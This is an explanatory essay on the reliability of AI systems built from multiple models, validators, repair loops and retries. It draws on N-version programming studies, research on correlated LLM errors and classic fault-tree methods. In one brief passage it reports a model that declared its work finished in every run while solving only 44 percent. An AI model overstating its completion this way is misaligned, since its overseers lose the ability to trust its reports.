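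Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together. At the 99 percent confidence level, Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The overlap was much larger for some pairs. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times, so we would expect about two joint failures if they failed independently. They failed together 325 times, although they were written at universities on opposite sides of the country. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line, where the angle at one of them is either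 0 or 180 degrees.

Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson later reported that a vote of three versions failed on about 0.004 percent of cases on average, compared with 0.07 percent for a single version, or roughly 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the average vote would have failed about once in a million cases, more than 600 times less often than a single version.

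The experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the task was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming process too casual. They had found very few identical faults in their own experiment, which used a stricter process. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about five years after they first presented their results.

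Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led project that included one of the critics later tested independence on 20 programs written with a method close to the stricter one. Its paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

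Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence. Their critics might still have been right that a stricter process reduces shared faults, but neither side had compared two processes on the same task. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should not calculate the benefits of voting by assuming independent failures, but they never claimed that voting was useless.

One of the critics' objections matters more for AI systems than Knight and Leveson allowed. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, and that different failures should not be counted as the same kind. Knight and Leveson answered that a program that produces no output when it should has failed. That is true of a system that must always act, but their 1986 paper describes systems that need not. On Swedish railways, two programs controlled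 the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Similarly, the travel assistant can ask a person to check when its two models give different totals, even if both are wrong, but it would not detect the error if both gave the same wrong total.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Cost used to be a major obstacle to writing many versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with multiple versions again. How much the extra versions help will depend on whether different models make different mistakes.

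Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models tested on four-option questions, pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models tested on a second set, where most questions had ten options, pairs did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

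Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose among them at random. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters for a voting system, because tempting options and shared flaws both lead models to vote for the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. On the larger set of models, each factor raised agreement by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones should therefore expect fewer failures, but shouldn't expect the remaining ones to be independent.

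These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often models are wrong together. It used nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given two statements, each judge decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

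For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. This is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same items. He then converted the average correlation φ into an effective number of votes. The formula comes from survey statistics. If k equally variable quantities have an average correlation of φ, the variance of their mean is 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The k correlated votes therefore steady the average as much as this number of independent ones:

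Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. As the number of judges grows, the result approaches 1 / 0.391, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would supply only about 2.6 effective votes. The first five judges supply 1.96.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right on about 94 percent. On two similar tasks and one task that asked which of two responses was better, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although choosing that judge requires knowing which one is best.

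The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't necessarily predict the accuracy of a majority vote, but here it comes fairly close. The judges were right 67.5 percent of the time on average. If each answer is either right or wrong, two independent voters with that accuracy, with ties broken at random, would also be right 67.5 percent of the time, and three would be right 75 percent of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72 percent, between those two figures.

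Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. A system that skips human review whenever its models agree would let all of those errors through.

Kohli attributes only 7 to 14 percent of the shortfall on the main task to shared difficulty, but he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. Some items may be easy for people but hard for language models. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, those items would count as hard, and the judges would fail on them together.

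A second concern is the answer key, because a judge that disagrees with a narrow human majority may not be wrong. This can't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and 1.99 on the task of choosing between two responses, which had fixed correct answers.

### Reducing the overlap

Kohli tried several inexpensive ways to make the judges differ more:

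| Change to the panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.18 |
| Reworded instructions | 2.17 |
| Answer options in reverse order | 2.15 |
| More randomness in the models' answers | 2.17 |
| Reasoning written out before the answer | 1.94 |
| Only the best judge from each family | 1.93 |

None of them increased the number of effective votes. Written reasoning made the judges' errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. The best stable method closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent voting, and on most tasks the stable methods closed almost none of it.

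The evidence on using models from different companies is mixed. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from rival companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping products, found a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But the 21 configurations still amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, and at a correlation of 0.34 even an unlimited number of families would amount to fewer than three. The *SynthAVE* panel beat its best member, unlike most of Kohli's panels.

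People's errors overlap less than models' errors do, but they are far from independent. Kohli estimated that ten people answering the same questions would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. He suggests that mixed panels of people and models, or panels of models with different architectures or specialised training, might do better than his panel, but he tested none of these. Halving the average correlation to 0.20 would raise the nine judges to about 3.5 effective votes.

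Littlewood and Miller's model suggests a larger change, which is to use components that tend to fail on different demands. In all of these experiments, the components worked from the same input. Kohli's judges read the same pairs of statements, and Knight and Leveson's programs processed the same radar data. The results therefore show that changing the programmer or model adds little when the input stays the same, but they don't measure how much different inputs or tools would add.

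For the travel assistant, one model could read the scanned expense report while an ordinary program adds up the transactions in the firm's card account. A smudge on the scan or a missing card transaction would then affect only one of the two. But both would work from the same question, so they could still fail together if the employee used "last year" to mean the firm's financial year and both interpreted it as the calendar year.

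Industrial engineers already give credit for such differences. Lundteigen reproduces a checklist for machinery that awards points for precautions such as different technologies, different physical principles and separate cables. The total determines β, which falls from 10 percent for a low score to 1 percent for a high one. Shared failures are so rare in this equipment that values of β rest partly on expert judgement. A developer could use a similar list to look for coupling factors in an AI system, but has no reason to expect the same values of β. The correlations between language models are much higher than those percentages would suggest.

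A better way to measure the overlap is to run the components on the same demands and count how often they fail together. Two components that each fail on 5 percent of 1,000 demands should fail together two or three times if they are independent, and about 12 times if β is 0.2. The test needs far more demands as the components improve. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and they are independent, they should fail together once in a million, so a team would need several million demands to confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, no feasible experiment could justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

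## What does a validator do to the reliability of a chain?

A validator accepts, rejects or sends back another component's output. Unlike a voter, it doesn't offer an answer of its own. It can err by letting a wrong output through (a false acceptance) or by blocking a correct one (a false rejection). The rates of these two errors can differ widely, so a single score is not enough to describe a validator.

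Suppose the travel assistant's model extracts the right total from 90 percent of expense reports, and a validator compares each total with the report before passing it on. The validator rejects 80 percent of the wrong totals and 5 percent of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 reports, the model gets 900 right and 100 wrong, and the validator passes 855 of the correct totals and 20 of the wrong ones. The assistant therefore returns a total for 875 reports, or 87.5 percent, and 97.7 percent of those totals are correct (855/875).

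The weakest-link score for this pair is the validator's catch rate, 0.80, which matches neither figure. The average of 0.90 and 0.80 is 0.85, which is close to the 85.5 percent of demands that get a correct answer, but only by coincidence. If the validator caught only 20 percent of errors, the average would fall to 0.55, but the same 855 employees would get a correct answer.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

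The model and the validator are in parallel or in series depending on what counts as a failure. If only a wrong answer counts, they are in parallel and the validator is a backup. The assistant then fails only if the model misreads the report and the validator misses the mistake, which happens on 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percent of demands. If giving no answer also counts, they are in series and the validator is one more link in the chain. The assistant then succeeds only if the model reads the report correctly and the validator accepts the result, which happens on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of demands.

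If a missing answer counts as a failure, adding the validator lowers the assistant's reliability from 0.90 to 0.855. Adding another validator lowers it again. The table assumes that two validators have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently:

| Validators | Demands answered | Answers that are correct | Wrong answers per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100 |
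| One | 87.5% | 97.7% | 20 |
| Two, and either can reject | 81.6% | 99.5% | 4 |
| Two, and both must agree to reject | 93.4% | 96.1% | 36 |

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems face the same trade-off. A system can fail to shut the plant down when it should (a dangerous failure) or shut it down for no reason (a spurious trip). *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses systems in which either of two channels can order a shutdown. The extra channel makes a dangerous failure less likely but adds its own spurious trips. A validator's false acceptances are like dangerous failures, and its false rejections are like spurious trips.

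Littlewood and Rushby weigh the two kinds of failure by multiplying the rate of each by the loss it causes and adding the results. For the travel assistant, suppose the employee loses ten minutes looking up the figure herself when an answer is missing. One validator prevents 80 wrong answers but leaves 125 demands unanswered, so it is worth having if a wrong answer wastes more than about 16 minutes. A second validator that can also reject prevents only 16 more wrong answers and leaves another 59 demands unanswered, so it is worth adding only if a wrong answer wastes more than about 37 minutes.

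Trying to avoid false alarms can also disable a validator. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two of its four engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this rule to prevent false alarms. The investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger the warning.

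A validator may also fail to run. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a validator that judges badly from one that didn't run properly or ran on the wrong version of the work. Suppose the travel assistant's validator crashes on 5 percent of demands. If the assistant then releases the unchecked total, wrong answers rise from 20 to 24 per 1,000 demands. If it withholds the total, the share of demands answered falls from 87.5 to 83.1 percent. A developer should make this choice deliberately, because many programs continue when a check fails to run.

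### Sending rejected answers back for repair

Instead of withholding a rejected answer, a system can try to correct it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for a component's reliability after checking and repair:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

- p is the component's reliability before the check.
- c, the catch rate, is the probability that the validator flags a wrong output.
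- r, the fix rate, is the probability that the repair corrects a wrong output that the validator flagged.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the probability that the validator flags a correct output.
- b, the breakage rate, is the probability that an unnecessary repair spoils a correct output.

The first term counts the correct outputs that survive the check, and the second counts the errors that the system catches and fixes. Checking helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb.

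Suppose c is 0.6, r is 0.7, f is 0.1 and b is 0.3. A component with a reliability of 0.80 improves to 0.86, but one with a reliability of 0.95 falls to 0.9425 because it has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. With these rates, the break-even reliability is about 0.933. A team that adds a repair loop to a weak model and later installs a better model should therefore test whether the loop still helps.

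The effect compounds over a chain. A ten-step chain succeeds 11 percent of the time when each step has a reliability of 0.80, and repair doubles that to 22 percent. At 0.95 per step, the chain succeeds 60 percent of the time, but the same repair process lowers that to 55 percent.

In Dastidar's paper, a company evaluates its own product, an AI business analyst called Leni. Leni uses three kinds of repair loop, and the paper describes the spreadsheet loop in the most detail. Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook with a tool that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them. A separate program, LibreOffice, then recalculates every formula, and a small model trained for the job compares the results with the user's request. If the small model finds a discrepancy, Claude tries to fix it. The loop runs at most twice.

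On 400 tasks from a public spreadsheet benchmark, the product succeeded 91.25 percent of the time, compared with 80.25 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 alone on the benchmark's leaderboard. But better prompts and the surrounding software accounted for 9.5 of those 11 points, and the repair loop added only 1.5 points, or six tasks. The loop ran on 397 tasks:

| | Workbook was correct | Workbook was wrong |
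|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted it | 357 | 32 |
| Validator flagged it | 0 | 8, of which 6 were repaired |

The validator caught only 8 of 40 errors, so c is 0.20, while r is 0.75 and f is zero in this sample. A weakest-link score that included the catch rate would be 0.20, although the system handles more than 90 percent of its tasks. The poor catch rate does little harm here because missing an error leaves the workbook unchanged. The false-alarm rate matters more to the system's safety. Dastidar estimates that the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent. Even if it were, and every false alarm ruined a correct workbook, the loop would still gain more (1.5 points) than it lost (about 0.9).

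On the same figures, the loop would gain more from better detection than from better repair. If the validator had caught the 32 errors it missed, and Claude had repaired three quarters of them, the product would have completed another 24 tasks. If Claude had repaired every error that the validator did flag, the product would have completed another two.

Another loop guards against questions with made-up premises, such as a request to apply an accounting method that doesn't exist. A small model splits each question into claims and judges whether each one is valid before the main model answers. On 100 questions with false premises, the product rejected the premise 97 or 98 times, depending on the main model, while the main models alone did so 87 and 91 times. To check whether the validator would also reject unusual but legitimate premises, Dastidar ran 100 difficult questions with valid premises,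 and the product refused none. Those questions did not imitate the style of the deceptive ones, so the test may have been too easy.

The third loop checks the result of each step in long research tasks and changes the plan if necessary. Its separate contribution was about one point, but Dastidar considers that estimate unreliable. The prediction that checking helps more on longer chains therefore remains untested in this product.

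### Models that check their own work

Dastidar also had Claude check its own spreadsheets in place of the small model, and the number of rescued tasks dropped from six to two, though these were single runs. Nobody tried a large model from another company as the validator, so the difference could come from the small model's special training or from its independence.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested more directly whether models overlook errors because the errors are their own. He planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and recorded how often the model still reached the correct answer. He defined the blind spot as

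1 − (success rate when the error is the model's) / (success rate when the error is the user's)

For example, a model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors and 28 percent of its own has a blind spot of 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models, none of which wrote out their reasoning before answering. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial sums to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions.

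The 64.5 percent figure is a relative gap between two success rates, not the share of their own errors that models miss, and Tsui warns that it depends on his use of planted errors. He also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When he showed these to the model as someone else's work, it caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. The model was evidently able to catch those errors but had missed them in its own output. The rest may have been beyond its knowledge.

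For natural errors, changing who seems to have made the mistake helps only a little. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and a second look at its output corrects 10.8 percent of its errors. Its reliability rises by about 1.1 percentage points. If the second look also made more than 1.2 percent of the correct answers wrong, reliability would fall overall.

Planted errors were much easier to fix. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error shrank the blind spot by 89 percent on average. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 57 percent of the planted errors without the added word and 90 percent with it, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, corrected 91 percent. Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because the usual examples of good answers almost never contain a mistake followed by a correction. Most current agents use reasoning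 models, so their blind spot is probably smaller. But a model with no blind spot is only as good at catching its own errors as anyone else's, and it may still miss most of them.

A model's decision that its work is finished is also a poor substitute for validation. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all its runs, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of them.

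### Repeated checks with shared blind spots

Adding more checks removes errors more slowly than it would if the checks were independent, because some errors are harder to spot than others, and those that survive one check tend to get past the next. Independent checks would each remove the same proportion of the remaining errors, so errors would disappear quickly.

Suppose half of all errors are obvious and half are subtle. A validator accepts 10 percent of the obvious errors and 50 percent of the subtle ones, or 30 percent overall. The first check therefore removes 70 percent of all errors, and five in six of those that remain are subtle. The second check removes 57 percent of the remaining errors, and the third removes 52 percent of what is then left. Each later check removes barely more than 50 percent, because almost all of the remaining errors are subtle.

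Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, develops this idea for any number of checks. Let α be the probability that the validator accepts a particular error, which varies from one error to the next. If the generator is right with probability p, and the validator never rejects a correct answer, the reliability of answers that pass k checks is

p / (p + (1 − p) × average of αᵏ)

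The formula for independent checks uses the average of α and raises it to the power k. Han's formula raises each α to the power k first and then takes the average, which gives more weight to the errors that are hardest to catch. He compares the two for a generator that is right half of the time and a validator that accepts 30 percent of errors, with a correlation of 0.3 between two checks of the same error:

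| Checks passed | Reliability if checks are independent | Reliability in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After one check the two predictions are the same, so testing a single check can't reveal the difference between them. After five, the formula that assumes independent checks underestimates the share of wrong answers by a factor of about 20. Going from five checks to ten would cut that share by a factor of about 400 if the checks were independent, but cuts it by a factor of only 2.6 in Han's model.

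If the validator never catches certain errors, reliability has a ceiling that more checks cannot raise. In the travel example, suppose the validator always accepts a tenth of the model's errors, perhaps because both misread the same handwriting. Even with no false rejections, 10 of the 910 answers that eventually get through would be wrong, limiting reliability to 98.9 percent.

False rejections can make repeated checks harmful, because each check removes some correct answers but none of the errors in the blind spot. With the original 5 percent rate of false rejection, and if the validator catches the other errors often enough to keep its overall catch rate at 80 percent, two checks bring the reliability of released answers to 98.7 percent, and a third adds almost nothing. Ten checks lower it to 98.2 percent and leave 45 percent of demands without an answer. Han shows that another check helps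 only as long as the validator accepts the remaining correct answers more often than the remaining wrong ones. In one of his examples, a validator accepts 67 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones on average, but enough repeated checks would drive the reliability of released answers toward zero.

Han tested his method only on synthetic data, so the tests show that it can recover the correlation when the data follow his model, but not how closely real validators follow that model. A team can measure its own validator by running it twice on a set of the generator's errors. If it accepts 30 percent of them on a single check, two independent checks would both accept 9 percent, while the correlated checks in Han's example would both accept 15.3 percent. The errors have to come from the generator that the team uses, because a validator might easily catch planted errors but miss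 the ones that this generator tends to make. The ceiling is much harder to measure, since errors that the validator always accepts look much like errors that it accepts 95 percent of the time.

Han concludes that a team gains more from changing the kind of check than from repeating the same one. The team could use a different family of models, a different type of input or an outside source of evidence. Kohli's panel of judges from seven model families suggests that changing the family may not be enough. The check in the spreadsheet loop is more plausibly independent, because LibreOffice supplies calculated values that Claude did not have when it wrote the formulas.

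### Retrying until the validator accepts

A system can also respond to a rejection by discarding the answer and generating a new one. If every attempt were independent, the travel assistant would eventually answer every demand, after an average of 1.14 attempts, and 97.7 percent of its answers would be correct.

But the demands that need a retry are often the hard ones. Suppose the model is right on 98 percent of easy reports and 18 percent of hard ones, and one report in ten is hard, so its overall accuracy is still 90 percent. Unlimited retries raise the share of demands that get a correct answer from 85.5 to 94.7 percent, but they also raise the share that get a wrong answer from 2 to 5.3 percent, because about half of the answers the validator accepts on hard reports are wrong.

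Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that cheap models could match expensive ones through repeated attempts. They had models write short programs and used the standard tests of two programming benchmarks as the validator. They then ran the accepted programs on much larger test sets to find those that were wrong. Weaker models produced more false acceptances, mainly on tasks whose standard tests were poor.

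On any given task, retrying can't make a model's accepted programs more likely to be correct. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't catch up even with unlimited computing power. Stroebl and colleagues found this to be true of several models compared with GPT-4o. When they accounted for the harm of releasing a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. If that harm was greater than the benefit of a correct program, the best number for some weak models was zero.

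The models in that study are now old, but the limit comes from the validator, so newer models don't remove it. Stroebl and colleagues noted one exception. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs never accepts an invalid one, so a system that uses it can keep trying for as long as its budget allows.

Later work calculated what retrying does to a whole chain. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider a chain in which a model errs with probability ε at each step. A validator checks each result t times, and the system retries until all t checks accept. Let A be the validator's false-acceptance rate and B its false-rejection rate. If the checks and attempts are independent, the probability that an accepted step is wrong is

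q = εAᵗ / (εAᵗ + (1 − ε)(1 − B)ᵗ)

A chain of n steps then fails with probability at most n × q. If the rates are the same at every step, it fails with probability exactly 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The average number of attempts per step is one divided by the denominator of q. For ten steps with the travel assistant's rates, this gives:

| Checks per attempt | Accepted steps that are wrong | Upper limit on chain failure | Chain succeeds | Model calls |
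|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% | 35% | 10 |
| One | 2.3% | 23% | 79% | 11.4 |
| Two | 0.5% | 4.9% | 95% | 12.3 |

The model calls in the table don't include the checks, which number about 11 with one check per attempt and 25 with two. More checks reduce the error rate only if the validator accepts wrong results less often than correct ones (A < 1 − B). With a perfect validator, the chain never fails and needs about 11.1 model calls.

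This calculation makes the independence assumption that Han's model drops. The limit of n × q is more robust than the formula for q because a team can measure q directly by counting how many accepted steps are wrong. This works even if repeated checks of one result miss the same errors, as long as new attempts are independent and q covers the hardest steps.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how often to check if the validator is perfect but a check costs as much as c model calls. Checking every k steps and redoing the last k steps after a rejection has an expected cost of

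(n / k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)ᵏ

Checking more often takes more calls but reduces the work that must be redone after an error. If errors are rare and each check takes few calls, the best interval between checks is close to the square root of c/ε, where c is the number of calls per check and ε is the error rate per step. With an error rate of 4.9 percent and one call per check, the full formula gives an interval of four steps.

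One test of this approach used GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with very large numbers. Without checks, the model completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. On another 100 chains, checking every four steps and redoing rejected segments produced 99 correct results and used the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain instead of 16. The validator was a program that could calculate the correct result of each segment, so the test shows how well retries can work with a near-perfect validator, which few real tasks have. The model's error rate also varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so the assumption of a constant rate did not hold even for this simple task.

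### A checker simple enough to be perfect

For most tasks, nobody can build a validator that is certain to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby asked what a team could claim if a checker were simple enough that it might be perfect. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. Its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so an assessor might believe its design has no faults.

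Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby show that

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs is unsafe, because both may fail on the same hard demands. Multiplication is valid here because p_B is the probability that B has any fault at all, and a hard demand that makes A fail has no effect on that. Littlewood and Rushby then make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The pair therefore fails only when A fails and B is imperfect, and the probability of this is A's failure probability multiplied by p_B.

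Assessors don't know either probability exactly, and their doubts about A and B may be related. For example, if A fails in testing, they might suspect that the engineers misunderstood what both systems were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of a common-cause failure, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. The limit is then approximately C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B, which gives a failure probability of about 2 in 100,000.

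Half of that total comes from C, the probability that both components rest on the same mistake. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 would make their product negligible, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000, because lowering p_A and p_B doesn't lower C.

The weakest part of the argument is the value of p_B. It expresses an assessor's degree of belief, and Littlewood and Rushby chose a cautious figure because, as they admit, nobody had experience of estimating it. Evidence for perfection can come from a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim of perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

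A language model used as a validator can't reasonably be called perfect, because it is too complex and has known errors. An ordinary program sometimes can be, if the property it checks is narrow enough. Suppose the travel assistant also pays expense claims, and a few lines of code block any payment above the amount that a manager approved. If the model attempts an overpayment on 1 claim in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the code has a fault, the assistant overpays on at most 1 claim in 100,000, plus any overpayments due to shared causes, such as a wrong amount in the approval record. This limit applies only to overpayments, so the code would still let through a payment to the wrong employee.

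## How is a system that mixes these arrangements calculated?

Most AI systems combine chains, backups and checks, so no single formula covers them. Engineers divide such a system into blocks small enough to calculate, then treat each block as one component of a larger system.

Suppose the travel assistant has two retrievers and needs only one of them to find the right expense report. The keyword retriever finds it for 85 percent of questions, and the semantic retriever, which searches by meaning, finds it for 80 percent. A generator, the language model that writes the answer, is right 92 percent of the time when it has the right report. A validator catches 75 percent of the wrong answers and sends them back for repair, which corrects 80 percent of those. The validator also flags 5 percent of the correct answers, and the repair spoils 20 percent of those. A formatter then enters the figure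 in the spreadsheet correctly 99 percent of the time.

### Defining the failure and drawing the system

The calculation starts with a sentence that defines failure. Lundteigen recommends that this sentence name the object, what goes wrong and under what circumstances. For the assistant, it could be: "The assistant leaves a wrong figure, or no figure, in the cell when an employee asks for last year's travel costs." Without the words "or no figure", a blank cell would count as a success, and the calculation would give a different result for the same components.

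The engineer then draws a reliability block diagram. The system works on a demand if there is a route from start to end that passes only through working blocks:

```
         +-- keyword retriever ---+
start ---+                        +--- generator with validator --- formatter --- end
         +-- semantic retriever --+
```

The block diagram looks like a software data-flow diagram, but its lines only show which components the system needs. Suppose the keyword retriever searched the flight records and the semantic retriever searched the hotel records, and an answer required both. The data-flow diagram might still show two searches running side by side, but the block diagram would show the retrievers in series. That change alone would lower the assistant's reliability from 0.921 to 0.645.

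A fault tree describes the same logic in terms of failure. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 to assess the Minuteman missile. The engineer puts the system's failure, called the "top event", at the top and works down to its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough to produce the event above, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. The assistant's top event has an OR gate with three inputs: retrieval fails, the generator with its validator fails, or the formatter fails. Retrieval has an AND gate because it fails only if both retrievers do.

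Engineers can always convert a block diagram into a fault tree, or the reverse, but Lundteigen finds that people who start with a fault tree tend to include more causes. A block diagram for starting a car might show the battery, the ignition, the starter motor and the fuel system. Someone who asks why the driver can't start the car may also think of a lost key. Similarly, asking why the cell might contain a wrong figure could remind the developer that some employees file their expense reports late, a cause that no component score would reveal.

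### From the diagram to a number

The structure function states which combinations of working components make the system work. Let k, s, g and f stand for the keyword retriever, the semantic retriever, the generator with its validator, and the formatter. Each is 1 if that part works on a demand and 0 if it fails. The assistant's structure function is

φ = [1 − (1 − k)(1 − s)] × g × f

It equals 1 for three of the sixteen possible combinations: g and f have to be 1, along with k, s or both.

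If the components are independent and each appears only once in the formula, the engineer can replace every state with the corresponding reliability. Lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recommend doing this one block at a time:

- Retrieval: 1 − 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.97
- Generator with validator, using the repair formula: 0.92 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.2) + 0.08 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.9588
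- Formatter: 0.99
- Whole assistant: 0.97 × 0.9588 × 0.99 = 0.921

The substitution can go wrong if a component appears more than once. A two-out-of-three vote with voters a, b and c fails if any two of them fail, so its structure function is

φ = [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − c)] × [1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)]

Putting 0.9 into this formula for each voter gives 0.99³, or 0.9703, but the correct reliability is 0.972. The first figure is wrong because each voter appears in two brackets, and the substitution treats the two appearances as independent. Kaufmann, Grouchko and Cruon (1977), in *Mathematical Models for the Study of the Reliability of Systems*, avoid this error by multiplying out the brackets first. A state is either 0 or 1, so its square equals itself, and they replace every a² with a. The result is ab + ac + bc − 2abc, which gives 0.972.

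Another method is to pick one component and calculate the system's reliability twice, once assuming that component works and once assuming it has failed. The system's overall reliability is the average of the two results, weighted by the probability of each case. University of Oslo lecture notes use this method for a "bridge", a layout that series and parallel blocks can't represent without repeating a component.

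An AI system could have the same layout. Suppose a firm runs two copies of a question-answering chain, each with a retriever and a generator. The retrievers have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.80, and both generators have a reliability of 0.90. A shared document store lets each generator read what the other copy's retriever found. Assume that the system always recognises a right document or answer if it has one. While the store works, the system needs only one retriever and one generator to succeed, so its reliability is 0.97 × 0.99, or 0.960. If the store is down, at least one copy has to succeed on its own, and the reliability is 1 − (1 − 0.85 × 0.90)(1 − 0.80 × 0.90), or 0.934. If the store works 95 percent of the time, the system's reliability is 0.95 × 0.960 + 0.05 × 0.934, or 0.959.

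The store helps because it turns a backup for the whole chain into a backup for each stage. The Oslo notes prove that backing up each component separately is always at least as good as adding a second copy of the whole system. But the proof leaves out the selectors, and backing up every stage needs more of them than backing up the whole chain.

### Systems that a repair can't make worse

These results apply to monotone systems, in which repairing a component never makes a working system fail. Some engineers call such systems coherent. The Oslo notes use "coherent" more narrowly, for monotone systems in which every component affects the outcome in at least one situation. Kaufmann and colleagues consider monotonicity a reasonable assumption, though not every real system satisfies it in their view.

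The validator and its repair loop can violate it. Suppose on some demand the validator would flag any answer, and the repair would correct a wrong answer but spoil a right one. The assistant then succeeds only if the generator fails. The calculation avoids this problem by treating the generator, validator and repair as one block, which either delivers a right answer or doesn't. Kaufmann and colleagues call a block a module if it shares no components with the rest of the system. If the developer also used the generator to rewrite the search queries, it would affect retrieval too, and she could no longer calculate the two blocks separately.

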